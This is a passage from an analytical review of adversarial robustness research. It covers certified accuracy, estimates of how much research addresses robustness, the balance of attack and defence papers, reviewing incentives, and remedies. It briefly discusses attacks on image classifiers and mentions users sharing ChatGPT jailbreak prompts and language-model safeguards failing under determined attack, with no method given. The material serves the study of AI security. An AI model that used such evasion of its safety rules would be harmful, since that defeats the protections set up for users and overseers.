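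Users would also benefit from knowing what share of certified answers is correct, which certified accuracy does not measure. Suppose a verifier certifies the network's answers on 68 of 100 test images, and 60 of those answers are right. Certified accuracy is 60%, but about 12% of the certified answers are wrong. Measuring this share takes extra work, because researchers can compute certified accuracy without running the verifier on misclassified images. Properties like those of ACAS Xu avoid the problem because they specify which advisories are acceptable throughout a region. Proving one shows that the network's advice there meets the requirement, not just that it stays the same.

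Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a published radius knows which changes cannot work and can start the search further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This makes sense against attackers who can only send queries, but an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates anyway.

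Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, which they call "security theater". This is plausible, particularly for users who do not know about norms and radii, but they present no data on how users of certified models behave.

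## How much research addresses robustness

Complaints that AI researchers neglect robustness often cite the percentage of papers that address it. Published percentages range from under 1% to over 8%, mainly because they count different sets of papers and divide by different totals.

### Less than 1 percent, by some counts

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on trained models and defences against them. By some counts, it makes up "less than 1 percent" of academic AI research, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023). This report followed a July 2022 workshop on attacks against AI systems, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on technology policy.

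The figure comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). It covers robustness, interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and reward learning (letting a system infer its goal from people). Toner and Acharya did a four-step search of a CSET map that groups scientific papers into clusters by their citations.

1. Choose keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example" or "safe exploration".
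2. Keep clusters in which at least 5% of papers contain a keyword and at least half are about AI. This left 42 clusters.
3. Read 20 to 30 titles from each and drop the clusters on other topics, which left 13.
4. Read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each, and drop clusters where less than 40% of the papers are relevant. This left eight.

The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers, or 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in clusters that consist mostly of AI papers. The three robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers, or 0.3%, so by this count robustness research was well under half the size that "less than 1 percent" might suggest. The share for adversarial machine learning as a whole may be somewhat higher than 0.8%, because Musser and colleagues think the count missed some research on privacy attacks.

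The count includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. Toner and Acharya estimate that between 79% and 96% of the papers in each robustness cluster are relevant, give or take 10 percentage points. They also expect that many relevant papers are in clusters they left out. Verification papers are especially easy to miss, because the robustness keywords include no terms for verification or certificates. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to topics.

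The total also includes old papers, such as one from 2000 that is among the most cited in the reward-learning clusters. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014, so robustness made up more than 0.3% of the research published around 2020.

### About 2 percent for AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, counts individual articles instead of clusters. Its *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, still about 2%.

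ETO defines AI safety very broadly, including explainability, bias, fairness and cooperation between people and AI systems as well as robustness and verification. CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, for example based on keywords, and kept each rule that was right for at least 74% of the articles it selected. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on all English-language AI articles in its database.

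ETO does not say how much of the 2% concerns robustness. The definition mentions adversarial examples, but articles are less likely to count under it if their main evidence is a gain on a benchmark. Papers on certified training typically present this kind of evidence, so the classifier may miss some of them.

The yearly share of safety research could have risen even though the 2% figure stayed constant. ETO reports that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to just over four times its starting level. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same period, so any rise in the yearly share was at most about twofold.

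Comparing ETO's editions to measure growth is riskier. The 2018–2023 edition attributes 30% of its articles, or about 13,500, to American organisations. ETO's country table for 2019–2024 lists only 11,829 American articles, although it also shows American output growing by 66% over those years. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, so the database, the classifier or the information on authors must have changed. The United States has 21% of the world's articles in the same table, which implies a total of about 56,000.

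### Eight percent at two conferences

A 2026 count covers only papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted 55,794 papers from 2019 onwards into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), though the 2026 figure includes only ICLR and ICML.

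Over all years, 298 of the safety papers concern adversarial robustness, which is what this field means by robustness. They make up 13% of the safety papers and 0.5% of all accepted papers. By comparison, 657 safety papers concern interpretability, and another 286 concern red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but there were only 105 safety papers in those three years.

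Even 0.5% is almost certainly too low. Five works discussed in earlier sections appeared at these conferences in 2019 alone: Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing, SmoothAdv, TRADES, the convex relaxation barrier, and the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues. These are very unlikely to have made up more than half of that year's research on AI safety. The low figure more likely comes from how papers were classified. "AI safety" meant risks from advanced models and misaligned goals, and a paper on certifying image classifiers could easily have been put in the separate class for reliability.

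The increase to 8.3% therefore mostly reflects growth in safety research on advanced models. It is little evidence of whether certification's share of research has risen or fallen. The 0.5% is close to the 0.3% from Toner and Acharya's clusters, but the similarity is weak confirmation because the two counts use different definitions, years and totals.

### Lists of adversarial-example papers

Nicholas Carlini kept a list of every paper on adversarial examples. It had over 1,000 papers according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. When updates to the list ended in September 2025, it had 13,697, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It grew by an average of a little over 2,000 papers a year between those dates.

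A group at Waseda University has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026. Publication seems to have sped up, but some of the increase may come from the change of method.

The classifier scores each paper by how much its wording resembles that of the original list, and the continuation includes every paper that scores at least 40%. On papers not used to train it, the classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen paper from the list higher than a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

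Such a classifier can still add many wrong entries, because most new papers do not belong on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 of 50,000 new papers belong there. A classifier that finds 95% of those and wrongly accepts 1% of the others would add 1,900 correct entries and 480 wrong ones.

Some of the entries for August 2026 are doubtful. One paper, scored at 71%, is about detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Another, scored at 73%, uses machine learning to protect websites from database attacks. Many others are about jailbreaks, prompt injection or poisoned training data, which are attacks on AI systems but not adversarial examples in the sense of small changes to an input. The figure of 2,806 papers is better understood as a rough count of research on attacking and defending AI systems.

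### Attack papers and defence papers

Some researchers worry more about the balance between attack and defence research than about the size of the field. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the papers cited by 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. Zhang classified papers as attacks if their main contribution was to exploit a weakness, and as defences if they mainly prevented, detected or certified against attacks, and excluded papers with no dominant contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks per defence.

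The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varies greatly by venue, averaging 2.10 at security conferences and 1.12 at AI conferences. Among the AI conferences, it is below one at ICLR (0.95), ICML (0.84) and NeurIPS (0.82), but much higher at the computer-vision conferences CVPR (4.64) and ECCV (17). The extreme ratios probably rest on few papers, since 17 attack papers and one defence paper would be enough to produce the ECCV figure.

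Counting the papers that surveys cite is biased, because the result depends on which surveys exist. Zhang notes that the five surveys with the highest ratios each cover a specific kind of attack, and that three surveys of specific defence methods cite mostly defence papers. The table shows how the ratio changes when some of these surveys are left out, using Zhang's counts for each survey before duplicates were removed.

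| Surveys included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the survey of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without the survey of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the five attack surveys | 409 | 515 | 0.79 |
| Without the three defence surveys | 733 | 312 | 2.35 |
| Without either group | 355 | 264 | 1.34 |

The survey of certified robustness, by Li and colleagues, supplies 162 of the 563 defence citations. Certification researchers often publish at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so this survey may largely explain why defences outnumber attacks there. With a different selection of surveys, the overall ratio could be well above two or below one. Excluding both groups of specialised surveys still gives more attacks than defences, which is some support for Zhang's claim, but only eight surveys remain.

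Zhang also examined 21 other surveys. The paper gives a ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them, and the average is 2.15. Averaging ratios exaggerates the majority, however. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another does the reverse, the average is 1.25 even though the two are balanced. In total, the 15 surveys cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, a ratio of 1.68. The average also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data), for which the paper lists 14 attacks and 68 defences.

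Much of this material concerns other problems, such as stolen models, deepfakes and leaked training data. Only three of the additional surveys cover adversarial examples and have counts for both attack and defence papers. Together they cite 108 on attacks and 83 on defences, a ratio of 1.30.

The gap appeared around 2016 and was widest in 2021. Its later narrowing may not be real, because surveys take time to write and cite few of the newest papers. Zhang acknowledges that the data reflect how surveys represent the field, not its total output, but still attributes the imbalance to incentives that favour finding weaknesses over fixing them.

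Attack papers can improve defences, so a surplus of them would not by itself mean that defence is neglected. Athalye and colleagues, for example, broke most of the defences they examined from ICLR 2018. Their attack paper probably improved later defences more than another flawed defence would have, yet it adds to the imbalance in a count like Zhang's.

### Certified training and verification

None of these counts isolates research on certificates. The closest is Toner and Acharya's smallest robustness cluster, which has 781 papers on testing and verifying machine-learning systems, or 0.04% of the AI papers on their map. This figure includes some papers on adversarial examples and others that test systems without proving anything about them. It may also miss papers on certified training, which often cite the literature on attacks and so may belong to the much larger cluster on adversarial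 examples.

The bibliography of Li and colleagues' survey includes 162 defence papers, which gives another rough indication of how much research there is. Some of these defences may not come with a guarantee, and a survey does not cite every paper on its subject. Both numbers also predate the most recent work. They suggest hundreds of papers rather than tens of thousands, but are too rough for a more exact estimate.

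### Why a small share does not show neglect

Research on robustness is neglected if more of it would do more good than the work it would replace. The percentage of research that addresses robustness cannot show this, because it does not measure the value of another robustness paper or of the work that paper would replace.

The percentage also depends on how fast the rest of AI research grows. If the number of robustness papers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while all AI research triples from 100,000 to 300,000, the share falls from 1% to 0.67%. If much of the new research applies AI to medicine or marketing, the lower share is not evidence that researchers value robustness less.

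Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems. Musser and colleagues also criticise the focus on adversarial examples, because few real attackers can change individual pixels. If they are right, robustness research could be too small overall and still include too many papers on pixel changes.

ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so citations do not suggest that other researchers ignore the subject. But the safety average covers everything in ETO's broad definition of safety, and a few famous papers can raise it considerably.

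The counts also leave out work that companies do not publish, so they can make defence look rarer than it is. A company that strengthens its spam filter may never describe the method, whereas an academic who gets past the filter will probably write a paper.

Judging whether the share is too small would require some measure of the harm that attacks cause, but the records are poor. Musser and colleagues looked at the cases that MITRE, an American research organisation, had collected by September 2022. Only one, in which users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages, resembled a standard type of attack that researchers study. Musser and colleagues warn that such collections probably miss most incidents, because companies have reasons not to disclose them. Their search also predates ChatGPT, whose users soon began sharing prompts that got around its safety rules.

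## How publication incentives shape robustness research

Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so reviewers' preferences affect what researchers study and how they present it. Several people in the field believe these preferences hold robustness research back or push it in the wrong direction. They argue mostly from experience, examples and citation counts, and the same facts have other explanations.

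### The headline number

According to Musser and colleagues, academics, companies and government researchers all have incentives to fixate on "marginal improvements in summary performance metrics". *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) puts much of the blame on peer review. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance, relevance and novelty. These are hard to assess, so reviewers fall back on checking whether a method beats the best previous accuracy. Researchers then abandon ideas that fall short, and others waste time trying the same ideas.

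A robust network usually has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one, so this habit could put robustness papers at a disadvantage. But Karl and colleagues write about machine learning in general and do not test for this effect. Leading conferences accepted the papers on Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and on TRADES, even though both methods reduce clean accuracy. Karl and colleagues also list the discovery of adversarial examples among influential negative results.

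The main result in a robustness paper is normally robust or certified accuracy. Pressure to improve this number probably misdirects robustness research more than it reduces the amount done, because it rewards the kind of small gains that largely disappeared in the repeat studies.

### One success against every possible attack

Zhang argues that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work on many models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less accurate. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that a model's users share. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, but reviewers expect a defence to work in more realistic settings.

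Zhang also thinks attacks keep their prestige longer than defences do. A weakness can remain an important discovery after the original exploit stops working, whereas a defence loses its value when somebody breaks it. New language models also give attackers a steady supply of targets, which makes it easy to publish something new.

Changes in reviewing cannot fully remove this asymmetry, because a single adversarial example is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Certificates reduce the asymmetry, because a better attack cannot overturn a valid proof. However, Zhang notes that certified methods often work on small models but not on larger ones, so researchers have to start again as models grow.

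One objection is that a young field needs attacks first to learn what to defend against. Zhang replies that the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field matured, and that researchers have already mapped the attacks in areas such as adversarial examples. Another objection is that plenty of defences exist but companies find them too expensive or awkward to use. Zhang partly accepts this, but argues that defences known only inside companies do not add to the field's shared knowledge of what works.

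### Broad claims and too few expert reviewers

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) complains that reviewers reject good defences with restricted threat models. As far as he can tell, a paper must claim that its defence works under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, to be accepted. He says that basically any paper making such a claim is wrong, so if he is right, reviewers are favouring papers that overclaim.

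He offers no data on rejected papers, and his claim doesn't fit certified defences well. A certificate has to state the norm and radius it covers, yet conferences have accepted many papers on certificates. His complaint is more plausible for empirical defences, whose scope is easier to exaggerate.

Carlini gives three reasons why so many defences are broken. First, evaluating a defence is difficult. Second, there are too few qualified reviewers for the 50 to 100 defences submitted to each of three leading conferences. If each of 75 submissions has a 5% chance of getting no expert reviewer, the chance that at least one gets none is about 98%. Third, researchers who break their own defence after six months of work have nothing to publish. They have limited time, and strong attacks on their own work can only make their results worse, though Carlini does not accuse anyone of planning a bad evaluation.

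Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe similar problems across machine learning. They suspect that the field grew faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand new architectures or be impressed by irrelevant theorems. A reviewer may also accept a flawed paper with strong results because the authors could submit it elsewhere without fixing it. Lipton and Steinhardt label this account speculation, but they give good examples of the resulting errors. In one, researchers had credited a series of gains in language modelling to new architectures, but a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best once all the models were tuned equally well.

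### A problem that is easy to score

A well-defined test can attract research even if few real attackers would follow its rules. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over 50 defence papers used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

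Their examples show that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Pirates who stream a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, since their viewers will put up with it. Spammers can design an image from scratch instead of altering one they were given. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong, which works better against a defence that lowers clean accuracy.

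Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the strongest defence on that dataset, against an attacker who could make any change that left the digit recognisable. The network's accuracy was 0% when they altered only background pixels. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce these rules in 2014. He and his colleagues intended them as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that this has not happened, because the best methods optimise the score directly. They see the number of papers as evidence that measurable rules encourage follow-up work. This is the best-supported incentive argument, though it does not show what the researchers who wrote those papers would have done otherwise.

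Small-norm robustness still has value as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can change an image freely can also change it slightly, so a network that fails against small changes is not secure against that attacker. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small changes can be useful basic research.

### Whether companies ask for robustness

Academic incentives would matter less if customers demanded robust models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most in security-sensitive fields. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. One security analyst thought attacks on AI systems looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

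The organisations interviewed gave adversarial examples low priority even among attacks on AI. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoned training data, six chose theft of their model, and two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each could pick only one.) Few of the organisations had products such as cars or drones, where altered images might matter more.

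Low demand may partly reflect a lack of knowledge. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, and many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against such attacks. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews at European start-ups, likewise found that most participants did not understand the subject well enough to secure their systems. The interview study *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites Boenisch and colleagues, who found little awareness of security and privacy threats among their 72 participants and attributed it to companies putting functionality first.

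In the largest of these surveys, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners. Organisations put more defences in place if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This suggests demand would grow with attacks, or at least with awareness of them. But most of this evidence predates the widespread use of language models, and none of it measures what companies would pay for a certificate.

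Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed one engineer who did not expect any system to be immune, but wanted to know its expected performance and the worst possible outcome. Certified accuracy provides something close to this, so demand for certificates may be higher than the low ranking of adversarial examples suggests.

### Difficulty and cost

A buyer may also have good reasons to turn a robust network down. Suppose a share q of a network's inputs come from an attacker who keeps to the threat model. The network's overall accuracy is then

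(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 99.5% and presumably close to zero accuracy under attack. The most robust network on RobustBench scores 93.6% and 75.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so its overall accuracy is higher than the ordinary network's once attackers supply more than about 7% of inputs. De Palma's certifiable network scores 55.1% and 36.8%, which raises that threshold to about 55%. Because it is worse than the RobustBench network on both measures, a buyer would choose it only for its proof of robustness. Differences in size and training data explain some of the gap between these two networks, and the calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Even so, users could reject certified networks for this task even if research incentives were sound.

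Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind, which Goodfellow uses to argue that researchers should estimate how often attackers will appear. In the comparison, one robust network was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

In the slides for the talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini agrees that defences are "really hard" but doubts that difficulty alone explains why so many fail. He compares the field with cryptography, which produced AES, a nearly perfect cipher, in under six years. Over a longer period, robustness researchers kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

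The comparison between ciphers and image classifiers is weaker than it looks, because cipher designers can choose any function that scrambles data well, whereas a classifier has to match how people see the world. AES also came out of an open competition in which experts attacked each other's designs, so its success may be partly due to incentives.

Spam filters are a more useful comparison. Email companies have had strong commercial reasons to stop spammers for decades, whatever academic reviewers prefer, and there is still no perfect filter. This shows that strong incentives are not always enough, although small-norm robustness may not be as hard, because spammers have more freedom than an attacker limited to 8/255.

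In the talk, Carlini also names certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most. It came from adding a diffusion model that other researchers had built to generate images. So at least one major gain depended on progress outside robustness research, and better rewards for defence papers might not have produced that progress any sooner.

### Another decade without progress?

Researchers have also moved on to language models. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on attacks and defences may fail to produce meaningful progress, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones.

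Besides the missing definitions of harm and of the attacker's limits, they cite the difficulty of automating the search for attacks. For images, gradient-based search finds stronger attacks than people can. Text consists of separate tokens, so gradients are less useful, and human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. A defender therefore has no reliable way to estimate the worst case or train against it. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes published results hard to reproduce.

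Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. The first is that researchers are finally working on real problems rather than worse ones, and that small-norm robustness was only ever a stand-in for these real problems. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for this shift in 2018, but it has made progress harder to measure.

A second view is that stopping harmful answers may be easier than classifying images robustly. An image classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a chatbot can always refuse to explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express dangerous knowledge. Some developers try to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, but similar detectors for adversarial images eventually failed.

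Others argue that several layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough, or that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that safeguards protect users and that average-case security may have improved, but object that complex, secret systems are hard to test and that most models still produce harmful text under a determined attack. Their objection is strong if the aim is a guarantee, but fewer successful attacks are still progress towards reducing harm, even though the worst case has barely changed.

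### Telling incentives from difficulty

If reviewers' preferences are the main obstacle, changing what they reward should change the results. One test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same defence paper that differ only in how broad a threat model they claim. A higher acceptance rate for the broader claim would support Carlini's view. A conference could also hide the results from reviewers for a random half of submissions, then check years later whether the defences accepted that way survived more attacks than the other accepted defences.

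None of Carlini, Karl and colleagues, or Lipton and Steinhardt ran such an experiment. Zhang comes closest by comparing venues. The ratio of attacks to defences is higher at security conferences than at AI conferences, which suggests that reviewing norms matter, since defending a network is equally hard wherever the paper appears. But authors choose where to submit, and the ratios depend on which papers the surveys cite.

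Adaptive attacks became normal practice after 2018, and ten of the 13 defence papers that Carlini and his co-authors examined in 2020 included one. The defences still failed, mostly for the same reasons as before, so the new norm had not improved evaluations enough. This is rough evidence that the main obstacle is the difficulty of evaluating a defence well. It does not rule out incentives, because authors still gained nothing from breaking their own work.

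Thousands of papers on adversarial examples appeared while the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly. This is consistent both with the problem being hard and with researchers spending their time on the wrong work, so the amount of research does little to distinguish the two explanations.

### Remedies

Reporting whole Pareto fronts, as Kaulen and colleagues did for certified training, stops researchers from presenting a different trade-off as a better method. But it takes a lot of computation, and users still cannot tell from a front which network to choose. Suppose three networks have clean and robust accuracies of (96%, 0%), (85%, 30%) and (84%, 60%). All three are on the front, but the second never has the highest overall accuracy, whatever share of inputs is attacked. Papers could also report the share of attacked inputs at which each network becomes the best choice.

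Confidence intervals are simpler to add, but three training runs are too few to confirm small gains. If two methods' results each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.1 points either way with three runs per method, and about 0.5 points with ten. Even with ten runs, most recent gains in certified accuracy at 8/255 would be inconclusive, so authors have little reason to report such intervals unless conferences require them.

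Separate review criteria for defences would address Carlini's complaint most directly. Reviewers could accept a narrow threat model if the authors justify it and test it properly. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. For example, a paper should not lose credit for reporting two negative results that it could have left out. Gilmer and colleagues describe a check that needs little expertise. If a defence seems more robust against a stronger attacker, its evaluation is incomplete. However, reviewers might treat separate criteria as a lower standard and accept more broken defences.

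Researchers have tried preregistration, in which they publish their plans before running the experiments. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on it, but Karl and colleagues report that preregistration "has not caught on" in machine learning, partly because of the field's pace. They propose a lighter version in which reviewers first judge the idea and experimental design without seeing results, then check the finished paper. A registered report goes further, because the journal commits to publishing the paper before the results are known.

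These formats would suit certified training well because authors can fix the verifier, time limit, tuning budget and number of seeds in advance. They would suit empirical defences less well because a good adaptive attack often depends on what researchers learn while trying to break the finished defence.

Venues for negative results have a mixed record. One online journal has seen little activity in recent years, and the organisers of a 2011 special issue never followed it up. The NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was still running in 2023. Lipton and Steinhardt's request for more critical writing at conferences has had more success. ICML published the position papers by Karl and colleagues in 2024 and by Rando and colleagues in 2026, though it is unknown whether such papers change anyone's research.

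Funding could pay for work that neither reviewers nor companies reward enough. Musser and colleagues recommend public money for security research and open-source tools, because "adding defenses can take hundreds" of lines of code, compared with two for adding a model. They also want governments to provide test facilities, modelled on an existing voluntary test for face recognition systems. Karl and colleagues want dedicated funding for replication studies. None of these measures would overcome fundamental limits on defences, but better tools would help the companies that told Kumar, Nyström and colleagues they lacked them.

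Prizes can reward results that would be hard to publish. A prize for breaking accepted defences would give people other than their authors a reason to test them. Some organisations already pay outsiders to find flaws in AI models, though Musser and colleagues say these schemes have mostly been used to look for bias. Karl and colleagues suggest that competition winners should describe what did not work, since their publication is already guaranteed. The organisers of iWildCam 2022, a competition on counting animals in camera-trap images, encouraged this.

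Of these proposals, separate review criteria and rewards for breaking defences address Carlini's concerns most directly. Conferences could try both on a small scale, and a randomised trial would also show how much of the problem is due to incentives.
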